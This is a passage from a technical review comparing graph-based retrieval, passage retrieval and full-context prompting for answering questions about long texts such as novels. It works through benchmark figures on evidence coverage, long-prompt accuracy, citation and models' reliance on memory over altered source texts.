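This may be because of how the team made the questions. For each answer, the model had to mark the beginning and end of one excerpt that supported it, and the team dropped questions whose excerpt didn't. A system that finds the right excerpt can therefore answer the question without connecting distant chapters. The graph systems may have been better at finding that excerpt, or the descriptions they add may have led to fuller answers that the judges preferred.

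Lin's results on questions about time are a weaker hint in the same direction. Scored by word matching, the graph system answered 34 of 45 correctly, against 30 for the text window. But the graph's gain was 5 points on questions about time and place together and 7 points on general questions, whereas Lin had predicted a larger gain on time and place. The two systems tied on questions about place alone.

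### Themes of a whole book or collection

Answering a question about themes requires many passages, since no single passage contains the answer. Komarov and colleagues compared graph systems on several kinds of task in the medical part of GraphRAG-Bench, again using a model to score correctness.

| Task | HippoRAG 2 | RAGU | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a fact | 72.4 | 54.2 | 26.2 |
| Reason from several facts | 68.4 | 53.7 | 20.2 |
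| Summarise | 65.0 | 64.1 | 22.6 |
| Write something new from the material | 56.9 | 59.0 | 14.4 |

HippoRAG 2 leads by 18 points on single facts, but RAGU catches up on summaries and is slightly ahead on creative tasks, where its answers also covered more of the relevant material (57.4 against 34.7). Merged descriptions of entities are probably more useful for a broad summary than for a precise fact. But answer format may explain part of the pattern, since it distorted the same team's other comparison. The results also don't include a passage-retrieval condition, so they help in choosing between graphs but not in deciding whether to use one.

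*PAGE-RAG* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) did include passage retrieval in a test of broad questions. The program treats a graph as an incomplete outline of the text. What it extracts to build the graph depends on the type of document, with characters and events taken from a novel and claims and supporting arguments from a theoretical work. Each node and edge links to the passages that support it. The program searches the original passages for every question. Depending on what the question seems to need, it can also add a node's neighbours, a path between several nodes or summaries of communities. It then checks whether it has enough evidence to answer.

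The test has 125 questions about a mixed collection of 61 documents totaling 619,000 tokens. It has no reference answers, so a judge compared PAGE-RAG's answer with another system's and chose the better one. The table shows the results for comprehensiveness.

| PAGE-RAG against | PAGE-RAG better | Tie | Other system better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage retrieval | 49 | 41 | 35 |
| GraphRAG | 39 | 21 | 65 |
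| LightRAG | 101 | 22 | 2 |

GraphRAG did best, as expected on the kind of question it was made for. PAGE-RAG's lead over passage retrieval, 49 to 35 without ties, could be chance, since a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 16% of the time. Passage retrieval was slightly ahead on how directly the answers addressed the question, by 27 to 23 with 75 ties.

In comparisons of this type, a judge model can favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, so testers should show each pair in both orders. Chen, An and colleagues corrected for this bias. A more basic problem is that the judge chooses between answers without checking them against the documents. An answer that covers more topics looks more comprehensive even if some of its claims are invented, and GraphRAG has more opportunities to introduce invented claims because it writes from several layers of generated text.

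### The graph or the source text?

The same team's test on two books shows more directly what the graph contributes. It uses 94 answerable questions about Jean Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation*, a work of philosophy, and 88 about Gabriel García Márquez's novel *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. The comparison systems are GraphRAG, LightRAG and a strong version of passage retrieval that combines keyword search with embeddings and then reorders the results. All the systems used the same model to write the answers, and the team marked the answers by both a strict and a lenient standard.

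| System | Baudrillard, strict | Baudrillard, lenient | García Márquez, strict | García Márquez, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAGE-RAG | 72.3% | 92.6% | 60.2% | 87.5% |
| Passage retrieval | 77.7% | 93.6% | 54.5% | 81.8% |
| LightRAG | 80.9% | 85.1% | 64.8% | 81.8% |
| GraphRAG | 52.1% | 67.0% | 48.9% | 70.5% |

When the scores for both books are converted into numbers of answers and added together, PAGE-RAG and passage retrieval each have 121 of 182 by the strict standard. By the lenient standard, PAGE-RAG has 164 and passage retrieval has 160. LightRAG is first by the strict standard, with 133, but third by the lenient one, with 152. GraphRAG is last by both standards.

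PAGE-RAG did better than passage retrieval on the novel and worse on the philosophy book. Chen, An and colleagues suggest that a graph is more useful for characters and events that recur across chapters, which is plausible. But the evidence is weak because there was only one novel, and the difference on it was five answers out of 88 by either standard.

The team then removed parts of PAGE-RAG and counted the correct answers again, by the lenient standard.

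| Version | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full system | 90.1% |
| Without paths and other hints from the graph | 87.9% |
| With the graph as first extracted, before cleaning | 86.3% |
| Without the search of source passages | 58.2% |

The system answers 58 fewer questions correctly without the passage search, when the reader has only what comes through the graph. It answers four fewer without the graph's paths and hints, which leaves 160 correct answers, the same number as the separate passage-retrieval system. The graph adds a little to the passages but is a poor substitute for them.

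The paths matter a little more on the questions for which PAGE-RAG used them. Removing the paths lowered accuracy on those questions from 94.1% to 89.7%, which is consistent with a drop from 64 to 61 correct answers out of 68.

Cleaning the graph made it easier to use. For *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the program first extracted 4,300 entities, 763 of them unconnected. Checking and merging reduced these to 1,919, with 175 unconnected. The system then found a usable path for 39 questions about the novel instead of 3, but the cleaned graph gained only seven correct answers across the two books.

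Lin saw a similar need for source text while developing the system for *Dream of the Red Chamber*. When the program used keywords to rank only the short pieces of text that support the graph's relations, it found all the needed evidence for 6.7% of the development questions. Ranking longer stretches of the novel around the same pieces raised this to 59.6%. An expert had rewritten the questions so that they shared few words with the answers, and the surrounding text supplied words that the short pieces lacked. The graph helped mark places in the novel, but the program needed the text around them to choose the right ones.

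### More evidence, but no better answers

Even when a graph brings in more evidence, the model answering the question may not use it. Chen, Razkenari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is GraphRAG Needed?*, using a medical database that describes about 129,000 diseases, drugs, genes and other items, with a ready-made graph of 8.1 million relations between them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered questions (apparently 109, judging from the scores) by naming the items that fit. The table shows how often the first item it named was right.

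| What the model received | First item right |
|---|---|
| Descriptions found by ordinary search | 61.5% |
| The same, with each item's direct relations added to its description | 69.7% |
| Descriptions and results from the ready-made graph | 64.2% |
| Descriptions and results from a graph that a program extracted from them | 56.0% |
| Results from the ready-made graph only | 13.8% |

Relations helped most when the team wrote them into the descriptions and used ordinary search. The model did worse with the extracted graph than with the descriptions alone, and the extracted graph is the closest to what a system would have for a novel. Most of these differences are uncertain because there were so few questions, except for the very poor result for the graph without descriptions.

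Chen, Razkenari and colleagues then let the graph search return more text. The share of correct items that it retrieved rose from 77.5% to 83.5%, but the share of questions with the right first item fell from 64.2% to 60.6%. That is a loss of only four questions, and a smaller increase in retrieval had raised the share slightly, to 66.1%. The pattern was much stronger for a model that searched the descriptions repeatedly without a graph. When it searched more broadly and duplicates were removed, the share of correct items retrieved rose from 83.8% to 94.4%, while the share of questions with the right first item fell from 68.8% to 54.1%. The problem therefore affects retrieval in general, and a higher recall score for a graph does not guarantee better answers.

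Komarov and colleagues found a similar result. On questions about single medical facts, RAGU retrieved more of the evidence than HippoRAG 2, but its answers scored 18 points lower.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have missed some correct items partly because of their position in the prompt. In the broadest graph search, the correct items it named appeared on average about 10% of the way into the retrieved text, and those it missed appeared about 37% of the way in. It also tended to name only one or two well-known items when a question had many correct answers. The model dates from early 2025, and newer models may make better use of long prompts.

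## Is it better to give the model the whole book or a selection?

The direct tests of graphs against the full text were mostly small or used weak readers. Much better evidence exists for ordinary retrieval against the full text. In either comparison, a system can fail because some of the needed evidence never reaches the reader, or because the reader doesn't use it. The chance of a grounded right answer is therefore

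P = C · U

where C is evidence coverage and U is how often a reader that has all the needed evidence answers correctly from it.

Suppose a novel fits in the context window, so C is 1.0, but the reader overlooks things in the long prompt, so U is only 0.80. A selection of passages might have a C of 0.75 and a U of 0.95, because a short prompt is easier to use. The full book then gives 1.0 · 0.80 = 0.80 and the selection 0.75 · 0.95 ≈ 0.71. To match the full book, the selection would need a coverage of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84.

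Finding everything needed is much harder when a question depends on several facts. If a search finds each of three facts independently with probability 0.7, it finds all three with probability 0.7³ ≈ 0.34. To find all three with probability 0.84, it would have to find each one about 94% of the time. These figures assume independence, but facts in the same scene tend to turn up together. With a 0.7 chance of finding each fact, the chance of finding all three could then be as high as 0.7.

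C and U also affect each other, because adding passages raises coverage but gives the model more irrelevant text. Measured accuracy can be higher than C · U, since models sometimes guess correctly or remember the book.

### Full novels against a few passages

Du, Hu and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 103 novels. A language model wrote the 1,124 questions from online plot summaries and passages of the books. It was told that each question should require several pieces of information and have one short answer. One question was why the defence in *The Law and the Lady* couldn't prove that Sara Macallan meant to obtain arsenic.

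They tested twelve models from mid-2025 or earlier. Only the models below had a context window large enough for every book. "Reasoning" means that the model works through the problem at length before it answers.

| Model | Three passages | Up to eight searches | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
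| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.5% | 52.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

With over a thousand questions, the margin of error is about 3 points, and the full text's lead is larger than that for every model here except GPT-4.1-mini. Even with all the evidence in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini answered only half the questions correctly, no more than it did from three passages, so the full text is of little use to a model that can't handle the length.

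With three passages, the choice of model hardly mattered. All the models scored between 43.5% and 52.3%, and on two-thirds of the questions they were either all right or all wrong. The results evidently depended mostly on the search, which found the needed text for perhaps half the questions. Searching repeatedly helped a lot. Of the questions that no model could answer from three passages, 73% were answered by at least one model after up to eight searches.

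Models with smaller context windows had more mixed results. When Du, Hu and colleagues counted only the books that fit, the full text averaged 62.4%, agentic retrieval 58.0% and passage retrieval 51.5%, but agentic retrieval beat the full text for 6 of the 14 model settings. Some of those losses came largely from formatting errors. With the full text, OpenAI's o1 failed to put its answer in the required format 31% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 about 26%. If all of those responses were marked wrong, o1's full-text score of 51.7% would mean that about 75% of its properly formatted answers were right, well above its score of 64.4% with agentic retrieval.

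Longer books were harder for every method. Passage retrieval was 6.8 points less accurate on the whole collection than on books under 128,000 tokens, full-text prompting was 6.3 points less accurate, and agentic retrieval was 5.5 points less accurate. A long book fills up the prompt and contains more misleading passages that a search could return. Among the models with a million-token window, only Gemini 2.5 Pro had steady full-text accuracy at all lengths.

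Besides the lack of a graph system, the main weakness of this test is that the selections are small. Three passages are only about 1,500 tokens, and even eight searches supply at most about 5% of a typical book. The test shows that capable models do much better with a whole novel than with a few pages of it, but a larger selection might have narrowed the gap.

### Larger selections

Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025), in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*, tested much larger selections. They cut each text into passages of up to 100 tokens and added those most similar to the question until they reached a fixed token limit. The model then received the passages either in order of similarity or in their original order.

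The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy on 229 multiple-choice questions about English texts averaging 184,000 tokens. RAPTOR searches a tree of summaries and original passages.

| Budget in tokens | Order of similarity | Order of the book | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2% | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| 5,000 | 82.6% | 85.9% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 | 86.0% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 20,000 | 86.9% | 91.4% | 84.4% |
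| 30,000 | 87.8% | 93.1% | 85.0% |
| 40,000 | 86.6% | 91.9% | 85.9% |

Increasing the passage budget from 1,500 to 30,000 tokens raised accuracy by more than 17 points when the passages were in book order. SagaScale's budget is at the bottom of this range. Putting the passages in book order made no difference at 1,500 tokens but added about 5 points at 30,000, presumably because a story with gaps is easier to follow than a shuffled one. RAPTOR did worse than plain passages at every budget, which is further evidence that generated summaries are a poor substitute for the original text.

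ReadAgent, the page-picking system, scored 90.3%. It used 86,000 tokens per question, and simple retrieval did equally well with 10,000.

The best amount of text depended on the model. GPT-4o-mini scored highest with 10,000 tokens, at 84.1%, and fell to 81.6% with 40,000, while GPT-4o kept improving up to 30,000. Newer models can probably use more than that before extra text lowers their scores.

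There is no full-text score to compare these results with, because most of the books were too long for GPT-4o. Laitenberger and colleagues did run the full text on QuALITY, which has 2,086 questions about documents averaging 5,800 tokens. GPT-4o scored 91.2% with the whole document, 88.9% with up to 4,000 tokens of it and 84.8% with up to 1,500. Leaving out about a third of the text lowered the score by 2.3 points, even on these short documents.

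Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions depending on the model. According to Laitenberger and colleagues, one from 2024 found that Llama 2 did as well with retrieval and a 4,000-token window as with full documents and a 16,000-token window. Another 2024 study, using the stronger GPT-4, found that full documents were better.

### Finding every fact

A search often returns only part of the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues measured this on 2,255 questions about 609 news articles, where each question requires two to four facts from different articles. With 10 passages of 256 tokens, the search found at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but every needed fact for only 19%. On questions that require an inference from several facts, it found every needed fact for 8%. With 100 passages, it still found every needed fact for only 71% of all questions.

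For a sample of 50 questions, they also counted how often the search found each individual fact. The last two columns of this table are calculated from that rate, assuming that facts are found independently.

| Passages | Individual facts found | Questions with all facts found | Expected for two facts | Expected for three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36% | 14% | 13% | 5% |
| 10 | 50% | 28% | 25% | 12% |
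| 25 | 68% | 44% | 46% | 32% |
| 50 | 76% | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| 100 | 84% | 64% | 71% | 60% |
| 200 | 96% | 90% | 93% | 89% |

The real coverage for two or three facts is close to what independence predicts, so the simple multiplication is a reasonable guide, at least for facts in separate news articles. Facts in a novel may be more closely connected, since the same characters appear throughout.

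Three models then answered the 50 questions, citing the lines they relied on. In the retrieval condition, the system searched all 609 articles. In the long-context condition, the prompt contained every article with needed evidence plus 20 others, about 58,000 tokens in all.

| Reader | 10 passages | 200 passages | Long context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 76% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 74% | 82% |
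| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 66% | 78% |

The two conditions drew on different sets of documents. The long-context reader was given the right articles, while the search had to find them among hundreds. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the gap as a consequence of searching a large collection. Someone with a question about one particular novel already has the right document, so the gap of 26 to 34 points at 10 passages probably overstates the advantage of using the full text in that case.

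With 200 passages, the prompts were about the same size and the search had found all the facts for 90% of the questions, yet retrieval was still 8 to 12 points behind. The missing facts for the other 10% could account for much of that gap. Passage order may explain some of the rest, because the passages were sorted by similarity, which did worse than document order in tests by Laitenberger and colleagues.

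### The same papers for both

Banerjee and colleagues also ran a pool-matched test, QASPER-MP, with questions about research papers on language processing. Each question came with 11 papers and identified the only relevant one by an author's name or two or three words of its title. The long-context reader got all 11 papers, while the retrieval reader got three paragraphs from them, either as a plain list or with each paper's title, abstract and section headings. A judge scored each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows the average scores for the 38 questions that can be answered from the papers.

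| Reader | All 11 papers | Three paragraphs, plain | Three paragraphs, with titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

All five models scored higher with the full text than with the better of the two retrieval versions, by 0.05 to 0.13. With 38 questions, that is a difference of only 2 to 5 answers, and the five results are not independent because every model saw the same questions. A larger run with 150 answerable questions and three open-weight models makes the finding more convincing. In that run, the full text led by 0.24 with GLM-5.2, 0.16 with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.07 with the small Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, with a margin of error of about 0.07.

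The selection was again very small, and it was badly indexed, since a paragraph seldom mentions its own paper's title or authors. Banerjee and colleagues partly fixed the index by adding the title to each paragraph before computing its embedding. This raised the share of questions with all the evidence retrieved from 43.5% to 61.0% in a harder version of the test, which searched about 280 papers and returned 10 paragraphs. GPT-5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 when it was given the 11 full papers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came within 0.04 of its full-text score. A good part of the apparent advantage of long context was due to a poor index. For a novel, a similar fix might be to label each passage with its chapter and the characters in the scene.

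### How much text a search has to return

A selection may have to grow with the book to include all the evidence. Banerjee and colleagues planted a sentence, such as the one about Stuart being vegan, in texts made from random pieces of books. They then counted how much text a similarity search had to return to include that sentence. When the question named brandade, so that nothing in its wording resembled the sentence, the search had to return about 1,900 characters from a 10,000-character text and over 202,000 from a million-character text.

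Both figures are about a fifth of the text. If roughly a fifth of all lines look more similar to the question than the line with the answer does, retrieving the number of passages that is enough for a short story will miss the evidence in a long novel. The test is deliberately hard, and questions that mention fish directly needed much less text. But real questions about novels often use different words from the book, and GroundedKG-RAG's graph search also returned about a third of *Robinson Crusoe*.

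### Right answers with incomplete citations

Giving a model all the evidence does not guarantee a grounded answer. In the long-context condition of the news test, GPT-5 answered 86% of the questions correctly, but it both answered correctly and cited all the needed lines for only 28%. The corresponding figures were 78% and 28% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 82% and 8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Typically, a model cited one of the needed facts and left out another.

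Retrieval seems to do better on this joint score when the selection is small. With four passages, GPT-5 scored 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 26%. But the search had found all the facts for only 14% of the questions, so many of the successful answers must have been based on incomplete evidence. The scoring rule probably explains this, because a fact that the search missed had no line number in the prompt, and the reader apparently didn't lose credit for leaving it out. The joint scores therefore can't show which approach is better grounded.

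The stricter planted-sentence test, which adds a sentence about the food to the one about the character, shows citation alone more clearly.

| Reader | Cited the sentence about the character | Cited the sentence about the food |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have skipped the second sentence because their training data already covered what brandade is. That would be harmless here, but a person checking the answer would find only half the argument. Long prompts don't always lead to incomplete citation, since the best models avoided it.

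### Does a long prompt make the reader worse?

*Lost in the Middle*, a classic paper that Nelson Liu and colleagues first released in 2023, tested models with the document containing the answer at different places in the prompt. The models did best when it was near the beginning or the end. This suggests that a model can overlook a fact in the middle of a novel even if the whole novel fits in its context window.

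Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that a long prompt can make a model less accurate even when the model can find the evidence. They put the information for a short task at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, where models should find both easily, and added up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays in between. Separately, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 exam-style questions, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24%.

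The essays might have distracted the model, so another version of the test used blank space instead. In one example, the prompt gives three facts: x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 plus 46. Without the blanks, the model correctly answers that x3 is 146. With 25,000 blanks, it repeats all three facts, works out that x2 is 100, and then concludes that it can't find x3 because x2 is unknown.

Du, Tian and colleagues then blocked the model from processing the filler at all, leaving only the greater distance between the information and the question. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list still fell from 97% to 47%. They think this may be because such distances are rare in training data.

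Larger commercial models were much less affected. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 7 points on any of four tasks, and Gemini gained 6 on one. The table shows Claude losing 68 points on the exam questions, but it also repeats the same row of numbers for two of Claude's other tasks, so it probably contains a mistake. The team also didn't check whether the commercial models could recite the evidence, because the models sometimes refused to. The experiment is strong evidence that length alone harms small models, but only weak evidence that it harms large ones.

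### When the question and the text share no words

Many tests of long prompts hide a sentence that repeats the wording of the question, which makes it easy to find. NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", avoids this overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To link the two, the model has to use background knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden.

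Small models can score much lower when the prompt is longer. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B falls from 36.7% at 4,000 tokens to 17.2% at 32,000, and Qwen3-4B from 30.6% to 4.0%. Changing how Qwen2.5-7B handles word positions raised its score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1% with the same text in the prompt, so much of the drop comes from how the model processes the text.

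For some models, a selection can work far better than the full text. In *UNREAL*, Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues (2026) had a model choose passages using its own internal representations of the text, then answer from those passages. On NoLiMa at 128,000 tokens, this raised the accuracy of the small model Nemotron 3 Nano from 1.0% to 24.8%. Adding passages improved accuracy at first because the search found more evidence, then reduced it because the extra passages interfered with answering. The gain was smaller on more ordinary questions, where a related model's F1 rose from 50.0 to 54.7 on texts of up to 256,000 words.

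Large models have become much better at this kind of task. Banerjee and colleagues tested models with NoLiMa-style questions about texts of up to a million characters, which is over 200,000 tokens and longer than most novels. The table shows the share of right answers to the harder questions, such as the one about brandade.

| Reader | 10,000 characters | 100,000 characters | 1,000,000 characters |
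|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69% | 81% | 81% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 56% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | 63% | 50% | 25% |

Each score comes from only 16 trials, so one answer changes a score by 6 points. Even so, GPT-5 clearly did far better at full length than Gemini 2.5 Flash or GLM-5.2. On the easier questions, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash made no mistakes at any length.

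*When Context Overwhelms* (2026) provides little evidence against long prompts, despite its title. It tested K2-Think-v2, a reasoning model with a million-token window, on three sets of questions. On NarrativeQA, the full text had an F1 of 0.048 out of 1, retrieval 0.035 and a combination of the two 0.050. No answer in the study exactly matched its reference, because the model wrote long explanations and the references were short. The F1 scores are too close to zero to show much about which method is better. On HotpotQA, the model hallucinated slightly less often with retrieval (10.3% against 12.3%), but its answers were no more accurate.

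### Quoting the evidence before answering

The model can also select the relevant passages from the full text itself. Du, Tian and colleagues first asked the model to copy out the relevant information, then gave it a new prompt containing only the copied text and the question. With 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral 7B, another small model, on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on questions about sets of documents. The method depends on the model finding everything in the first step, so it helps only when the model can find the information but fails to use it correctly in a long prompt.

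Asking for citations in the same answer can have a similar effect. In the news test by Banerjee and colleagues, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's long-context accuracy from 68% to 82% and GPT-5's from 82% to 86%, but lowered Gemini 3 Flash's by 2 points. Accuracy fell much further for two weaker models, from 75% to 54% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 75.5% to 48% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, perhaps because they struggled to find the answer and keep track of line numbers at the same time.

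*LongR* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to quote useful parts of a document while reasoning, by rewarding them for doing so. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 61.5% on a set of tasks with 128,000-token prompts, compared with 54.9% for the same model rewarded only for correct final answers.

### The newest models

Scores on simple long-prompt tests rose quickly during 2026. In one common test, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one. In March, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at a million tokens and Gemini 3 Pro 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on prompts of between 512,000 and a million tokens. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 96.3% in that range and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, as the programmer Simon Willison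 noted on his blog. GPT-6.2 Astra is its successor, so it is unlikely to be much worse.

In another test, GraphWalks, the model has to follow links between nodes from a list that fills the prompt. Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5, a close relative of Claude Fable 5, come second-hand from the website Agentpedia. The model's F1 for finding all the nodes a certain number of steps away was 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. It can follow connections through a very long text, but it makes more mistakes as the text gets longer.

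Models make many more mistakes on harder material. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests them on long, fragmented medical records, where they have to combine information from many documents, as insurance reviewers do. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, followed closely by GPT-6 Astra at 41.7%. These scores depend on medical judgement as well as reading, and results for novels may differ. But they suggest that a model that can find any sentence in a million tokens may still fail to put together everything that matters.

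None of these results covers Gemini 4, and none compares a late-2026 model's answers from a whole novel with its answers from a large, well-ordered selection. If such a model uses evidence in the full text 95% of the time and evidence in a selection 98% of the time, the selection must contain the needed evidence about 97% of the time to match the full text. A search might achieve that for a question about a single clearly worded fact. It is unlikely to for a question that depends on three facts in different chapters, because it would have to find each fact about 99% of the time.

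## When does a model answer from memory, or without enough evidence?

A model can have the right text in its prompt and still answer from what it learned in training. It can also guess when the text is on topic but lacks the needed fact. Neither a longer context window nor a graph prevents these problems, which often occur together. For example, if a search of the altered *Robinson Crusoe* returns only the lament about having no companion, a model that answers "Friday" is guessing from memory.

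### Textbooks with altered facts

*Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Jain, Cui and Chen, 2025) used KnowShiftQA, a set of 3,005 multiple-choice questions about five secondary-school textbooks. The textbooks contain deliberately altered facts, with the surrounding text kept consistent with the changes. In one book, for example, night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light instead of infrared. The altered fact is the right answer, and the true fact is one of the wrong options.

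The study compared OpenAI's file search, a ready-made form of passage retrieval, with GraphRAG's local search and its whole-collection mode. GPT-4.1-mini answered the questions in every condition. The systems searched one passage, 30 passages or the whole textbook.

| Text to search | Length in words | Which system did best |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | about 315 | All scored high, with OpenAI's search generally ahead |
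| 30 passages | about 9,500 | All scored high, with OpenAI's search generally ahead |
| Whole physics or chemistry textbook | 68,000 or 77,000 | OpenAI's search, level with GraphRAG's local search or slightly ahead |
| Whole history, geography or biology textbook | 146,000, 165,000 or 258,000 | GraphRAG's local search |

GPT-4.1-mini's high scores on single passages, where the search is unlikely to miss the altered fact, suggest that the model usually follows the text when that fact is in its prompt. GraphRAG's lead on the three longest books therefore probably comes from finding the altered sentence more often. When a search misses that sentence, the model is likely to choose the true fact, which is still among the answer options. The test can't distinguish these cases from those in which the prompt included the altered sentence but the model still chose the true fact.

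The prompts also matter. Jain and colleagues told all the systems to trust the supplied source over their training. They also had to edit GraphRAG's prompts, because some that it generates by default allow answers to include "relevant real-world knowledge outside the dataset". That wording encourages the model to answer from memory, which is the error the test is meant to detect. They didn't test the original prompts, so their results don't show how much harm the wording does.

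GraphRAG's lead may not carry over to novels. In a separate test with unaltered texts, a model judged which of two answers agreed better with the reference answer. On questions about single facts in *Moby-Dick* and *Little Women*, OpenAI's search had a win rate of 0.815, counting ties as half a win, compared with 0.435 for GraphRAG's local search and 0.250 for its whole-collection mode.

### Altered graphs

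In the master's thesis *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, Dell'Oro changed the facts in a graph instead of a book. The test has 1,462 general-knowledge questions, each with its own graph. Dell'Oro replaced the answers in each graph at four levels. The first three were slight, significant and comical changes, such as moving a year by 3, 30 or 100 respectively. At the fourth level, most answers became a meaningless string of eight characters.

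Two graph systems, Graph Constrained Reasoning (GCR) and Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), then searched for chains of relations leading from the subject of the question to an answer, and GPT-4.1-nano answered from those chains. The table shows how often it gave each of the two answers, the altered one and the original. In the remaining cases it gave neither.

| Change to the graph | GCR, altered answer | GCR, original answer | RoG, altered answer | RoG, original answer |
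|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 64% | 10% | 50% | 21% |
| Significant | 52% | 11% | 39% | 20% |
| Comical | 63% | 10% | 42% | 25% |
| Meaningless string | 24% | 21% | 7% | 35% |

RoG chooses relations without looking at the answers, so it found at least one correct chain for 87% of the questions at every level. The share of altered answers still fell from 50% to 7%, even though the evidence was equally available. A sensible reader might well distrust a string of random characters, because it looks like a database error. The slight changes better indicate what happens with a revised textbook or an unusual contract, and even with those changes, the model using RoG gave the original answer to about a fifth of the questions.

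A stronger model isn't necessarily more faithful. Dell'Oro tested the full-size GPT-4.1 on only 86 questions. With RoG and the meaningless strings, it gave the original answer 57% of the time. It could also answer more questions from memory, getting 76% of its questions right without a graph, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1-nano on the full set.

ClashEval, an earlier test with altered documents, found something similar. Dell'Oro reports that when a document contradicted a correct answer from memory, GPT-3.5 switched to a wrong answer in 62.6% of cases and GPT-4o in 31.3%. When the document was right and GPT-4o's answer from memory was wrong, GPT-4o kept its wrong answer in only 4.1% of cases. A general assistant should resist false documents, but this resistance is a problem for someone who wants to know what a particular document says.

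### Contradictions in a long prompt

Banerjee and colleagues tested the same conflict with full-context prompting, using the line about falafel containing minced lamb and another about black coffee containing milk. They compared these with lines that agree with common knowledge, such as the one about brandade containing cod. For the joint score, the model must again give the right answer and cite both planted lines.

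| Reader | Right answer, text agrees with common knowledge | Right answer, text contradicts it | Joint score, text agrees | Joint score, text contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 79% | 72% | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28% | 8% | 8% | 5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 12% | 5% | 6% | 4% |

GLM-5.2 did about as well when the text contradicted what it had learned. GPT-OSS-120B lost most of its right answers, but it failed on 72% of the questions even when the text agreed with what it had learned, so most of its trouble was with reading the long text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash kept their high accuracy but cited the evidence less completely. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the Claude Sonnet models declined more sharply, especially on the joint score.

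A right answer is weak evidence of faithfulness in this test. Asking which character cannot eat falafel implies that one of them can't, and the only vegan planted in the text is the obvious candidate. A model can name that character without accepting that falafel contains lamb, so checking whether it used the text means checking whether it cites the line about lamb.

### Telling the model to use only the text

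The usual remedy is a grounding instruction, a sentence in the prompt telling the model to answer only from the supplied material. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) tested this instruction with six models and 125 questions about Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. The scores are F1 for word overlap, from 0 to 1.

| What the model received | Only the supplied facts allowed | Own knowledge allowed |
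|---|---|---|
| Facts selected for the question | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Facts selected for a different question | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| No facts | 0.035 | 0.299 |

A low score in the middle column of the bottom two rows is good, because the supplied material doesn't contain the answer. With no facts in the prompt, the instruction cut F1 from 0.299 to 0.035, and a reworded version cut it to 0.019. The models can evidently avoid answering from memory when the evidence is completely missing.

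When given facts for a different question and allowed to use their own knowledge, the models scored 0.551 on questions they could already answer and 0.006 on those they couldn't. Nearly all of their score without the relevant facts therefore came from memory. They would have no such memory to use for a private document that wasn't in their training data.

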